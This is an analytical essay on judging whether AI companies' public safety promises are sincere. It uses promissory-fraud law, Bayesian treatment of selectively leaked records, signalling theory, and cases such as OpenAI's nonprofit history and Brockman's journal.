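# What AI companies say in private and in public, and what the difference shows about their safety promises

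## How private records can count as evidence about public promises

AI companies make public promises about safety. They publish policies on when they would hold back a dangerous model, pledge money or computing power to safety research, and tell legislators which rules they would accept. Sometimes a leak, a lawsuit or a former employee reveals what people inside a company were writing at the time. Outsiders then compare the private and public statements to try to judge whether the company meant what it promised.

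OpenAI's founding promise shows how hard it can be to interpret private records, because a line from one founder's journal fits two different readings. In December 2015, OpenAI (2015) announced itself as a non-profit laboratory "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Its founders wanted an institution that could put a good outcome for everyone above its own interest. In November 2017, one of them, Greg Brockman, wrote in his private journal that he could not say they were committed to the non-profit: "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". (A B-corp is a for-profit company with a stated public purpose.) Elon Musk, a co-founder who later sued, quoted the line in a court filing as a sign of deceit. In its reply, *The truth Elon left out* (2026), OpenAI printed longer passages and argued that Brockman was working out why he should not make a promise he might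 break.

OpenAI makes ChatGPT and is now a public benefit corporation controlled by a non-profit. Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, makes the Claude models and competes directly with OpenAI. Meta owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp and builds its own AI chatbots into them. METR is a non-profit research group that tests what AI models can do and reviews the companies' claims about risk.

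In September 2026 the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed slower development within nine hours of each other. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, described their new position as safety over growth, "even at a cost". Later that month ABC News, in *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), asked what the companies had to gain from slowing down.

### What a sincere commitment is

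A *sincere commitment* is a promise that the company intends to keep even if it loses money, time or market position by doing so. That condition matters most because any company will test its models before release when testing takes little money or time and no rival is ahead.

The rest of the definition concerns the speaker's state of mind. *Lying by promising* (Marsili, 2016) argues that a promise is insincere only if the speaker does not intend to keep it, believes he will not keep it, or both. The condition about belief matters for companies because an executive may intend to fund a safety team but privately expect the board to refuse the money, and on Marsili's account that promise can be insincere too. A company has no single mind, so the intention that counts has to be that of whoever can keep or drop the promise, usually the chief executive and the board.

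American law calls an insincere promise "promissory fraud", and lawyers have considered how to prove it. *Promissory Fraud Without Breach* (Ayres and Klass, 2004) quotes a Victorian judge's remark that a man's state of mind is "as much a fact as the state of his digestion". The paper also distinguishes not intending to perform from intending not to perform, which courts tend to confuse. Conditional intent lies between a firm plan to keep a promise and a firm plan to break it. A company has this kind of intent when it promises to pause if its models become dangerous but privately adds "unless a competitor is ahead". The promise misleads because the company kept the condition to itself.

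Their main example applies well to safety policies that say the company "may" do something. Leona signs a contract with Donald: within a year she will either buy his land for $100,000 or pay him $5,000. She breaks no promise if she pays the $5,000 and doesn't buy. But if she had decided from the start never to buy, and only wanted to keep the land from a competitor, she misled Donald, who set his price on the understanding that she might well buy. A company is in the same position if it reserves the right to pause but has already decided that it never will.

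In *New Rules for Promissory Fraud*, Ayres and Klass (2006) propose that courts judge the honesty of an ordinary promise by reading it as a claim that performance is at least 50% likely, unless the evidence points to another figure. They add that a person can misstate her own intention without knowing it. That seems especially easy in a large company, where the person who announces a policy may not be the one who later has to fund it.

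### Four gaps that look alike

When a private record conflicts with a public promise, people usually accuse the company of lying. A promise is a lie, in the sense used here, only if the decision-makers did not intend to keep it, or expected to fail, when they made it. The best evidence of this is a record written at or before that time by someone with the authority to decide.

A change of mind leaves very similar records. The founders of a laboratory may mean every word in 2015, learn what computing power costs, and want something else by 2017. Ayres and Klass give this as the reason that breaking a contract does not by itself prove fraud. The most important date is therefore when the company last repeated the promise, which may be long after it first made it. A company that keeps repeating a promise after its leaders have privately abandoned it is lying, even if it meant the promise at first.

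Records of disagreement among staff are the most quotable, but they are often the weakest evidence. If a researcher writes to a colleague that the safety policy is a sham, the message shows what the researcher thought. The chief executive may think otherwise, and in a company of thousands somebody will hold almost any opinion. Such a message is stronger evidence when it reports a fact that others can check, such as a cancelled test or a budget that never arrived.

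A company may also break a promise it meant to keep, because it underestimated the work or lost the people doing it. The difference between failure and insincerity matters little to anyone harmed by an unsafe model, but it affects the remedy. Deadlines and audits help a disorganised company much more than they help with one that never intended to comply. Repeated failure eventually becomes some evidence of insincerity, since people who intend to do something expensive usually budget for it.

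### How internal records come out

An *internal record* is anything that people inside a company write or say without intending to publish it, such as memos, chat messages, journals, draft policies and minutes. Outsiders see only a small part of this material, and someone has always chosen which part they see.

A *leak* is a release without the company's permission, and the leaker chooses what to release. Most writing on leaks concerns governments. A Salem Press reference article describes leaking as a weapon in bureaucratic infighting, often highly selective in favour of the leaker's side. Leaders do not always object. The legal scholar David Pozen counts only about a dozen criminal cases against leakers in United States history, and his *The Leaky Leviathan* calls the gap between official condemnation and enforcement dramatic. As the Federation of American Scientists' *Leaks* summarises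 his explanation, leaks give officials a covert way to send messages and manage perceptions. The parallel with companies is loose, because a company can sack a leaker more easily than a government can prosecute one. Still, a leaked memo that flatters its author should raise the suspicion that the author did not object to the leak. A self-serving leak can still be accurate. According to Reason's *Government by Leak*, the FBI official known as Deep Throat leaked on Watergate as a move in a bureaucratic war, and what he exposed was real.

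*Compelled disclosure* is a release that a court, regulator or legislature requires. In a lawsuit, each side must hand over relevant documents, and the opponent then picks out the worst lines. Piedmont Exedra reported from the *Musk v. Altman* trial that six weeks of Brockman's 2017 journal ran to roughly a hundred typed pages, and that Musk's side relied on select comments. A court lets the other side answer with the surrounding pages, as OpenAI did, but that context may not settle the matter. The judge cited the journal evidence when she refused to decide the case without a trial, according to Local News Matters. Two weeks into the trial, Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) reported that no smoking-gun document had yet emerged, and the judge remarked that the case came down to whom the jurors would believe.

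Accounts by current and former staff are a third source, but which accounts come out depends partly on what people remember and whether they hold a grievance. People who are content with their employer rarely contact journalists, and people who hold shares or have signed confidentiality agreements have reasons to keep quiet. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources who believed that the gap between AI's power and human control was widening dangerously fast. That is a lot of people to risk talking to a journalist, but it is a small share of two companies with thousands of staff, and the number doesn't show what the others think.

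Finally, a company may let in an *embedded evaluator*, an outside assessor whose access to internal systems or data is close to an employee's. The company agrees to the scope and often keeps some right to redact passages, so it helps select what gets reported. But an evaluator, unlike a leaker, has a duty to report reassuring findings as well as alarming ones, which matters a good deal for the arithmetic below.

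Retelling a private record can introduce new errors. Brockman wrote that it was "not super clear how we get there", but Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI cofounder's notes seemingly point to plan with Altman to oust Musk* quoted the line without the "not". The wording of public promises can also change. The 2015 announcement, as reproduced in Conn's *OpenAI Announced* (2015) for the Future of Life Institute, called for AI to be as widely distributed "as is possible safely". The version now on OpenAI's site lacks "safely".

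### How far one damning memo should move a reader

The standard tool here is the *likelihood ratio*: how much more probable a piece of evidence is if the company is insincere than if it is sincere. Take a reader who starts at 50% that a company is sincere. A damning memo appears. Suppose such a memo would exist with probability 0.2 in a sincere company, where people also grumble and exaggerate, and with probability 0.6 in an insincere one. The likelihood ratio is 0.6 / 0.2 = 3. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the new belief in sincerity:

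(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.25

So the reader's belief falls from 50% to 25%. This big drop is correct only if the reader would have been just as likely to see the memo had it not been damning.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (Read the Sequences) uses the example of a coin that is equally likely to be weighted towards heads, landing heads two-thirds of the time, or towards tails, landing heads one-third of the time. Someone flips it ten times and reports that flips 4, 6 and 9 came up heads. If the speaker had decided in advance to report those three flips, whatever the results, the chance that the coin favours heads is about 89%. If the speaker reports every head and no tails, the other seven flips were tails, and the chance is about 6%. The same true report supports opposite conclusions, depending on how the speaker chose which flips to report.

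Now apply this to a company. A lawyer searches 2,000 messages, and each one is damning with probability 0.001 if the company is sincere and 0.003 if it is not. The ratio for a single message is still 3. But the reader has learned only that the search turned up at least one:

- sincere company: 1 − 0.999^2000 ≈ 0.86
- insincere company: 1 − 0.997^2000 ≈ 0.998

The likelihood ratio shrinks to about 1.15, and belief in the company's sincerity falls only from 50% to about 46%, because the private records of sincere and insincere companies alike would almost certainly contain something to quote.

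The result changes again if the searcher reports everything found. In 2,000 messages, an insincere company should yield about six damning ones and a sincere company about two. The probability of finding exactly one is 0.27 if the company is sincere and 0.015 if it is insincere, so a full search that finds only one should raise belief in the company's sincerity, to about 95%. Four or more would count against the company. Readers discussing *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* made the general point that a weak case from a capable and motivated arguer is evidence against that arguer's conclusion. This applies only when the searcher had wide access and every reason to publish everything, which isn't true of a frightened employee who photographs one page.

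Forensic scientists have had a similar argument about DNA databases, with a different answer. If a profile matches one person in 100 million by chance and the police search a database of a million, some defence lawyers want the jury to hear the figure 1 in 100. According to a post on the Oxford University Press blog (2025), that is the chance of getting some hit from the database, but the jury needs the chance that this particular match is a coincidence. Balding and Donnelly, in *Evaluating DNA profile evidence when the suspect is identified through a database*, find that the search makes the match slightly stronger evidence, intuitively because it also cleared everyone else in the database. A search through one company's messages doesn't rule out other suspects in this way, because all 2,000 messages belong to the same suspect and the harmless ones are usually left out.

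The calculation assumes that the messages are independent, meaning that one damning message makes the next no more likely, but real messages come in conversations. Suppose the 2,000 messages form 100 conversations of twenty, and each conversation is either entirely damning or not damning at all. The probabilities of finding something damning become about 0.10 and 0.26, and belief falls to 27%, nearly as far as with the unsearched memo. Finding a damning exchange is therefore stronger evidence when messages cluster, but the number of damning messages is less informative, because twenty from the same conversation amount to roughly one piece of evidence.

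All these figures are invented, and nobody knows the true rates for any AI company. But the general point still applies: selection removes most of the value of common kinds of evidence, such as sarcasm about the safety team, and barely weakens rare kinds, such as a signed plan to break a promise. If each message had a one in 10,000 chance of containing such a plan at an insincere company and a one in a million chance at a sincere one, finding a plan in a search of 2,000 messages would still cut belief in the company's sincerity to about 1%. Yudkowsky warns against using "that evidence was filtered" as an excuse to ignore whatever one dislikes.

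### Why private words are not automatically true

Private messages are written for an audience too, so a damning one may not reveal what its author thought, although the discussion so far has assumed that it does. People tend to overlook this and treat private words as sincere and public words as a performance. An executive who writes to staff may want to calm them or to win an argument with another department, and one who writes to the board may want a budget. People who have been through a lawsuit also write with the next one in mind. Signalling theory studies how the audience affects what a statement is worth as evidence.

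Antitrust lawyers call an incriminating internal document a "hot doc", and they disagree about how much such documents prove. *Hot Docs vs. Cold Economics* (Manne and Williamson, 2005) argues that business people write them for business purposes, that courts easily misread them, and that they persuade far more than they prove. Antitrust law mostly asks what a company's conduct did to the market, and aggressive language in an email is a poor guide to that. That objection doesn't apply to whether a company's promise was sincere, which is a question about intent, but the risk of misreading remains. The paper also quotes the law professor Spencer Weber Waller, who thinks that sophisticated corporations spend too much on strategic planning for anyone to dismiss the results. His argument best supports relying on records such as a plan that moved money or staff, which is much harder to explain away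 than a remark in a chat.

A journal entry may record a view that the writer held for only one evening, even though the writer had nobody to persuade. Brockman testified that his journal was a "stream of thought" in which he tried to puzzle things out, and that it contained contradictory statements. He had an obvious interest in describing it that way, but many people do keep journals like that.

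## Why some promises are believable and others are not

An AI company can publish the same safety promise whether or not it intends to keep it. Signalling theory, a branch of economics, explains how outsiders could tell the difference, mostly from what the company would lose by lying. A speaker is believable if it has no motive to lie, or if it has done something that a liar would not find worthwhile.

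### When words alone carry information

*Cheap talk* is a statement that the speaker can make or break without losing anything. It can still be informative, as *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) shows with the example of a job applicant called Sally. Her employer has a demanding job and an undemanding one, and doesn't know how able she is. If Sally would be unhappy in the wrong job, she tells the truth about her ability and the employer can safely believe her. But if she wants the demanding job whatever her ability, because it pays better and nobody can monitor her work, she would claim to be able even if she weren't, and the employer learns nothing from her claim.

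A safety promise to a regulator is usually weak evidence that a company is careful, since reckless companies also want to seem careful. Promises to job applicants can be more believable. A company that plans to hold models back for months has some reason to tell applicants the truth, because engineers who want to release models quickly would be a poor fit.

Many cases lie in between, where the speaker wants to shade the truth but not to abandon it. Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, proved that a speaker in this position reveals only a range in which the truth lies. (The theorem stands, although Kono and Kandori (2021) had to correct the proof.)

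Suppose a company knows how risky its model is on a scale from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely, and wants the regulator's estimate to be 10 points too low. An exact figure won't be credible, because the regulator would add 10 to whatever it heard, the company would then subtract another 10, and so on. Two vague messages would be credible if "low" meant anything from 0 to 70, making the regulator's best estimate 35, and "high" meant 70 to 100, making it 85. A company whose true figure is 70 wants an estimate of 60, which is 25 points from either, so it doesn't care which message it sends. Companies below 70 do better with "low" and companies above 70 do better with "high". No company gains by lying, provided it dislikes an estimate above the one it wants as much as an estimate equally far below.

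In this example, the regulator can narrow the true risk to a 30-point range if the company admits high risk, but only to a 70-point range if the company offers reassurance. The less the two sides' interests agree, the less talk can convey. If the company wanted the estimate to be 25 points too low, the "low" range would cover the whole scale and the regulator would learn nothing.

Another outcome is always possible, in which listeners ignore everything and speakers therefore have no reason to say anything meaningful. Economists call this "babbling". Farrell and Rabin think it is absurd when the speaker has no motive to lie, because real people start from the ordinary meaning of words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. Farrell and Rabin also remark that people seem to lie less than game theory suggests. So a bare promise from an AI company is probably a little more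 credible than the theory suggests, though an outsider can't tell which executives dislike lying.

The theory of cheap talk doesn't cover statements that listeners can check. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models of "verifiable disclosure", in which a speaker can withhold information but can't lie. A test score that outsiders can reproduce is one example, and a company that publishes only some of its scores makes people suspicious about the rest. A company's statement about what it intends to do next year is cheap talk, because nobody can inspect an intention. When four laboratories endorsed slower development in September 2026, their endorsements were close to cheap talk, because an endorsement doesn't stop any training run and a company loses much less from a slowdown that also binds its rivals than from slowing down alone.

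### How much an act has to cost

A *costly signal* is an act that an insincere company would lose more than it gained by copying. The economist Michael Spence introduced the idea in 1973 to explain why people take degrees in subjects they may never use. If able students find the work easier, a degree can reveal ability even when it teaches nothing useful. *Undermining Mental Proof* (Wojtowicz and DeDeo, 2025) gives the general requirement that the act must bring a net gain to the type that performs it and would bring a net loss to the other type if it did the same. The two types may face different costs, as Spence's students do, or the same cost but different benefits.

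A delayed product launch fits the second pattern. Both companies lose the same profit, but the sincere one also values the extra safety. Write *c* for the lost profit, *s* for the value that a sincere company puts on the added safety, and *b* for the benefit of credibility. The sincere company delays if *b* is greater than *c* − *s*, its net cost. The insincere company gets nothing from the added safety, so it refuses to delay if *b* is less than *c*. The delay separates them when both conditions hold:

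*c* − *s* < *b* < *c*

Suppose a delay costs a company 6 in profit but earns it credibility worth 5. A sincere company also values the added safety at 3, so it delays and comes out 2 ahead. An insincere company places no value on the added safety, so it would lose 1 by delaying and launches on time instead. Observers can then tell the two companies apart by whether they delay.

Now suppose credibility is worth 8, perhaps because a legislature is about to decide how strictly to regulate the industry. The sincere company gains 5 by delaying and the insincere one gains 2, so both delay. The likelihood ratio is now 1, and a reader who began with a 50% probability that the company is sincere should stay at 50% after seeing it delay.

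That result assumes that outsiders keep rewarding delay in full even when it is no longer evidence of sincerity. Suppose instead that the reward is 8 times the probability they assign to a company being sincere. If every company delayed, that probability would stay at 50% and the reward would be only 4, less than the 6 that an insincere company loses by delaying. In equilibrium, a third of insincere companies delay. A delay then raises the probability of sincerity from 50% to 75%, which makes the reward 6 and leaves insincere companies indifferent between delaying and not. Delay becomes wholly uninformative only if the multiplier is 12 or more. Sceptical audiences therefore discourage some imitation by making it less profitable.

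A sincere company can also respond by delaying longer. If credibility is worth 8, a delay that causes a loss of 9 would again separate sincere companies from insincere ones, since the sincere company's net loss would be 6. Because the value of credibility changes, the same act can be good evidence of sincerity in a quiet year but poor evidence in the month before an important vote.

### Paying now, paying later

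In 1997, the political scientist James Fearon distinguished two ways to make a threat credible, and both apply to promises. A *sunk cost signal* requires the sender to give up something at the outset that it can't recover. *Tying hands* means making a promise in a way that brings a penalty if the sender later breaks it. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, pointed out that these differ both in when the sender takes the loss and in whether the loss depends on what the sender does afterwards. Combining these two differences gives four mechanisms. The AI examples in this section are invented.

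| Mechanism | When the company pays | Does the bill depend on keeping the promise? | Illustrative AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | Now | No | A company gives up a profitable launch season to run extra tests |
| Reducible cost | Now | Yes: keeping the promise recovers some or all of the money | A company deposits $100 million with a trustee, who returns it when the company publishes a promised audit |
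| Instalment cost | Later | No | A company signs a five-year contract to fund outside evaluators and can't cancel it |
| Tying hands | Later | Yes: the company pays only if it breaks the promise | A company agrees to pay its customers $100 million if it releases a model without the promised tests |

A sunk cost is evidence of what the company wanted when it paid, but it doesn't change next year's incentives, because the money is gone whether or not the company keeps its promise. Tying the company's hands with a penalty for breaking the promise does change them, and a large enough penalty will make even an insincere company keep its word. Someone who cares only about whether the tests happen may therefore prefer a penalty clause to even strong evidence of the company's good character.

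Real acts tend to mix the mechanisms. Quek's main example is a nuclear base that the United States builds in an ally's country. Building the base is a sunk cost, and maintaining it is an instalment cost. He adds that some instalment costs have a commitment problem, because the sender may stop paying. The same problem arises whenever a company pledges money or computing power over several years, because the later instalments are only promises unless something penalises the company for stopping.

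People may not respond to signals as the theory predicts. Quek asked 1,707 American adults to judge a threat by "Country X" to go to war over territory, after telling them that the threat had cost X 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. With sunk, instalment and tied-hands costs, a cost of 10 made the threat more credible than a cost of 0, but a cost of 2 did not. Reducible costs raised credibility even at 2. The experiment was deliberately artificial and concerned threats between countries, so it's weak evidence about how regulators or journalists judge companies, but it suggests that modest sacrifices may go unnoticed.

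Tying hands is less reliable when the technology may become far more valuable, because a penalty that looks large today may look trivial beside what the promise-breaker could gain later. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) calls this the "power shift" problem. The paper considers how the United States could reassure its rivals that it wouldn't use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. An aggressive state could feign restraint until it was strong enough, then renege. The paper also describes a "type shift" problem, in which the people in charge change, or the same people come to want something else.

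Both problems carry over to companies. A penalty of 10 will stop a company from breaking a promise to gain 8, but not to gain 80. A company that believes it may soon build something worth trillions of dollars is in roughly the second situation with any fine it could now face. Patell and Guest therefore also consider what they call "foreclosure guarantees", acts that make the forbidden conduct very difficult or impossible. For a company, the equivalent might be giving an outside body physical control over whether a training run can proceed. Few businesses would agree to that, so it would be very good evidence if one did.

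### One speaker, two audiences

So far we have considered a speaker with one listener, but AI companies have several audiences and tell them different things. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) shows when a speaker will be honest in private and when they will be honest in public.

In the model, a speaker knows which of two things is true and talks to two listeners, separately or together. Each listener has a figure for each possible truth, which measures how much the speaker gains if that listener believes the truth rather than the falsehood. A negative figure means the speaker has a reason to lie. In private, the speaker is credible to a listener only if neither of that listener's figures is negative. In public, both listeners hear the same message, so the speaker is credible only if the two listeners' figures add up to at least zero for each possible truth.

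Take a chief executive who knows whether safety testing is behind schedule. The safety team needs to know, because it will otherwise work on the wrong problems. Investors would react badly to bad news. With invented numbers:

| What is true | Gain if the safety team believes it | Gain if investors believe it | Total in public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing is behind | +2 | −5 | −3 |
| Testing is on schedule | +2 | +5 | +7 |

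In private, the executive tells the team truthfully whether testing is on schedule. In public, the executive would claim that it was on schedule even if it were behind, so the claim is uninformative even when it's true. Farrell and Gibbons call this "subversion", because adding the public as a second audience destroys honest communication with the team. They give the example of letters of recommendation, whose writers may be less candid if the subject will read them.

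The reverse can also happen. Suppose the company knows whether it plans to move fast or cautiously. Privately it would like investors to expect speed and the government to expect caution, whatever the truth, so neither should believe it. Now suppose it has to address both at once:

| What is true | Gain if investors believe it | Gain if the government believes it | Total in public |
|---|---|---|---|
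| The company will move fast | +4 | −3 | +1 |
| The company will be cautious | −2 | +5 | +3 |

Both totals are positive, so the company tells the truth in public, although it would lie to each audience in private. Farrell and Gibbons call this "mutual discipline". Their own examples are a firm that wants a high bond rating from one audience and low wage demands from another, and a politician who faces both liberal and conservative voters.

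Speaking to investors and legislators together makes a company's claims about its plans believable only if those plans affect how much each audience's belief is worth to it. A fast company may need investors' money more, to buy chips, and a cautious one may gain more from a government that recognises its caution. If each audience's good opinion were worth the same to both companies, whatever one gained overall by telling the truth, the other would lose, so both would tell the more profitable story. That seems a real possibility for AI companies, so it is only sometimes reassuring to hear one address both audiences at once.

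In an intermediate case, called one-sided discipline, a strong motive to be honest with one audience outweighs a weak motive to deceive the other. In the two-by-two model, a speaker who would be honest with each listener in private will also be honest in public. That result holds only because the model has just two possible truths. In a master's thesis, *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences*, McLean (2008) allowed three and found cases where private communication works but public communication fails. In laboratory experiments reported in *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, Battaglini and Makarov found clear evidence that adding an audience changes communication between a speaker and the original listener.

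The model gives some guidance about which private records to trust. Leaders and staff share an interest in accurate engineering facts, so a message to the safety team about a failed test deserves considerable weight. They share less of an interest in accuracy about the company's motives. Leaders want to keep employees who might resign over recklessness, so they want those employees to believe the company is careful whether or not it is. A memo to all staff about the company's values is therefore not much better evidence than a press release. A private pitch to investors that plays down safety may be just as unreliable, since investors may want to hear about growth.

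What a government wants to hear depends on who is in office. One administration may reward caution, while another may care more about staying ahead of foreign rivals. The public holds many different views and eventually hears much of what companies tell other audiences. Farrell and Gibbons leave reputation out of their model and assume that claims neither bind the speaker nor directly reduce its payoff. In practice, a company that deceives investors risks a fraud case, so its formal statements to them don't fully fit that assumption.

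An executive who expects a memo to leak to journalists has to consider investors and legislators as well as staff, so the totals in the right-hand column start to matter. Frequent leaks may therefore make later internal records less candid. Other things equal, a memo from a company that has never had a leak should count for more than one from a company whose memos often leak.

Sometimes a speaker does best by revealing nothing. Farrell and Gibbons imagine a boss with two candidates for one promotion. Each will stay if she thinks she has a reasonable chance and leave if she learns that she has lost, so a boss who wants to keep both says nothing. An AI company may be in the same position if its safety researchers stay as long as they think it is reasonably likely to be cautious, and its investors stay as long as they think it is reasonably likely to move fast. A policy that says the company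 "may" pause lets both groups keep hoping. A company might therefore prefer vague wording to a clear commitment in either direction, so the wording doesn't prove that it has secretly decided against pausing.

### How *Decoding Intentions* judged OpenAI and Anthropic

In October 2023 CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, applied Quek's four mechanisms to AI in *Decoding Intentions*. The paper's three case studies cover military AI, governments' talk of "democratic AI", and companies that release large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Helen Toner, a co-author, sat on OpenAI's board and quarrelled over the paper with the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, shortly before the board dismissed him.

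CSET defines costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender loses something if it backs down. That definition fits tying hands better than sunk costs, which the sender bears whether or not it backs down. CSET's examples are also broad. They include public commitments to test models (tying hands), investment in testing facilities (a sunk cost), continuing verification of AI systems (an instalment cost) and investment in more interpretable models (a reducible cost). Whether any of these would deter an insincere company depends on the sums involved. A public commitment to test models binds a company only if someone would notice a missed test and could do something about it.

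The comparison of OpenAI and Anthropic focused on two decisions. When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in 2023, it published a "system card", a document describing a model's risks and how it was tested. Researchers interested in the model's risks received it well, but the paper judged it less successful as a signal of OpenAI's commitment to safety, because the release of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed it. Competitors had hurried to catch up, and Google had created a "green lane" to speed products through internal review. The paper said this looked very much like the race to the bottom that OpenAI had said it wanted to avoid.

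Anthropic held back its chatbot, Claude, until another company had released a similarly capable product. According to a paper quoted in The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*, the delay showed Anthropic's willingness to avoid "exactly the kind of frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release appeared to spur. The paper describes the lost revenue as an instalment cost that made Anthropic's safety commitments more credible.

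This reading is reasonable, but it probably overstates what the delay proved. The strength of a signal depends on how much the company expected to lose when it decided, and in 2022 few people knew how much a chatbot would be worth. Even OpenAI intended ChatGPT as a fairly inconspicuous "research preview". If Anthropic expected a similarly modest reception, it thought it was giving up much less than it did. The delay also ended after a rival had released a chatbot. So it was decent evidence that Anthropic didn't want to start a race, but much weaker evidence that it would stay out of one that others had started.

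The judgement of OpenAI has a different problem. ChatGPT's release strongly affected competitors, but an act can start a race without showing that anyone wanted one. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* itself warns that not all signals are intentional, and that companies may think about costs differently from governments. The release was good evidence that OpenAI would launch a product without the detailed published testing it later gave GPT-4, but poor evidence that its leaders didn't care about a race.

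### Why costly acts are hard to read

To apply the separating condition, an outsider needs to know what a company gave up by acting, and companies seldom publish that. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release generally. DGI's *The Deferral Trap*, from the University of Maryland, reports that the company judged the model's hacking abilities too advanced for general release and gave access only to selected partners, so that defenders could prepare. The company appears to have given up sales of its best product.

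The investor newsletter UncoverAlpha's *The Era of Subsidized AI Model Usage is Over* didn't dismiss the hacking risk, and noted that the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. But it called the limited release "convenient", because Anthropic was already short of the computing power it needed to serve its existing models. If that's right, and a general release would have brought in little extra money, the cost of holding back in the worked example might be 2 instead of 6. With credibility worth 5, an insincere company would then hold back too. Anthropic may well have had both reasons, the hacking risk and the shortage of computing power. To judge how strongly the decision indicates sincerity, an outsider would need the company's own estimate of the revenue it was forgoing, which tends to appear only in internal records.

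Commercial motives raise a similar problem even when the costs are visible. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has described "synergies" between safety work and models that appeal to businesses, telling Fortune that "Businesses value trust and reliability". If caution wins corporate customers, a company indifferent to safety would be cautious too. Anthropic has cited its own costly decisions as evidence of good faith, but the strength of that evidence depends on how much of each cost it recovered through sales. Still, a company that earns money by being careful has a reason to stay careful, whatever its leaders feel, as long as customers can tell careful companies from careless ones and will pay for the difference. A promise to hold back a very profitable model would test a company's commitment, because keeping it would no longer be in the company's commercial interest.

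The objection that a rich company can afford to imitate is partly mistaken, because a company with $100 billion in the bank still loses money if it spends 6 to gain 5. Wealth does matter indirectly. Large companies often have more to gain from credibility, since a single law can affect far more of their revenue, and that can push *b* above *c*. A small company may be sincere but unable to survive the delay that would prove it. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, makes the related point that expensive signals may be incompatible with competitive success. If so, the absence of a costly signal is weak evidence that a struggling company is insincere, and over time the market may remove some of the companies that do send one.

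Wojtowicz and DeDeo argue that effort is evidence of what someone thinks only while it's hard to fake, and that language models now let anyone produce the results of careful thought without doing the thinking. Their main example is the sincere apology. A long, detailed safety policy is open to the same doubt. It is now weaker evidence that somebody at the company spent months on the subject, although the test results in it may still be hard to obtain.

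### Judging conduct apart from promises

Some people conclude that outsiders should pay much less attention to explicit commitments. Rosenstock argues that a commitment to behave ethically signals ethical intent only if companies that make such statements reliably behave better than those that don't. Any visible action can be a signal, even if the company didn't intend it as one. On this view, outsiders should look at what a company lobbies for, whom it promotes, how it treats staff who raise concerns and what it does when a rival launches first.

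A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What could be more topical on the EAF*, includes one critic's case against Anthropic, which cites broken or diluted commitments, lobbying against strong regulation, and governance that the critic doubts would hold up under pressure. The lobbying and governance would be relevant even if Anthropic had never promised anything. But the lobbying in particular is open to more than one reading, because a sincere company can oppose a safety bill that it thinks is badly drafted.

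Conduct is harder to stage than statements, because a press office can write a commitment in an afternoon but can't easily arrange five years of budgets and promotions. Conduct becomes less reliable as evidence once companies know what outsiders are watching. If journalists start counting safety researchers, for example, a company can change job titles to raise the count. Rosenstock lists this kind of gaming among the problems that any system of signals has to solve.

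Explicit promises remain useful because they let outsiders identify a breach, and nobody can penalize a company for a breach they can't identify. If a company promises to run a named test before every release, outsiders can say exactly what would break that promise. A company that publishes only general principles can't be caught in the same way, so a company's willingness to be specific is some evidence that it intends to keep its promise, at least when someone can check.

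## OpenAI's nonprofit promise and Greg Brockman's journal

OpenAI's first safety promise was about its legal form. Its public announcement in December 2015 stressed that a laboratory with no need to earn a financial return could put everyone's interests first. Sam Altman was more specific in a private email to Elon Musk on 20 November 2015. He wrote that the by-laws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity, and that researchers' contracts would refer to this rule. OpenAI (2024) published the email in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*.

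The email is some evidence that Altman took the safeguard seriously, because he proposed to write it into binding documents. But he was also courting Musk, a rich donor who worried about AI. Musk doubted the structure and replied the same day that an ordinary company with "a parallel nonprofit" would probably be better.

The founders were already telling each other things they did not tell the public. Brockman and Altman had planned to raise $100 million, but Musk urged them to announce $1 billion to avoid "sounding hopeless", and offered to cover whatever others did not give. OpenAI reported in *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (2024) that Musk gave less than $45 million and other donors gave more than $90 million. Ilya Sutskever, the co-founder who led the research, told Musk that the "open" in OpenAI meant sharing AI's benefits and that it was "totally OK to not share the science", and Musk answered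 "Yup".

### The talks of 2017

By the summer of 2017 the founders believed they needed far more computing power than donations would buy. Their goal was artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match or exceed people across a very broad range of activities, and Sutskever thought it would take up to $10 billion of hardware. Brockman reported in July that Musk thought the non-profit had been right early on but might not be any longer, and that Brockman and Sutskever agreed. On 21 July Brockman emailed Musk a plan to keep OpenAI a non-profit until the end of the year and make it a for-profit research and hardware company in 2018.

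The founders then fell out over who would control the new company. *How Elon Musk left OpenAI, according to Greg Brockman* reports that Musk had just given each of his co-founders a Tesla when he demanded full control at a meeting in late August, and that they refused. In mid-September he wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", and his wealth manager registered a public benefit corporation for the purpose. Local News Matters reported that one proposal would have given Musk a bare majority of the shares and Brockman and Sutskever 11% each.

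On 20 September Brockman and Sutskever wrote to Musk and Altman that they had made a mistake. They feared a structure that could leave Musk with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They also admitted that the prospect of a financial return within two or three years had been driving their decisions. Musk answered nine minutes later that they could start something of their own or "continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit". He said he would give no more money until they firmly committed to stay. Altman replied, "I remain enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!"

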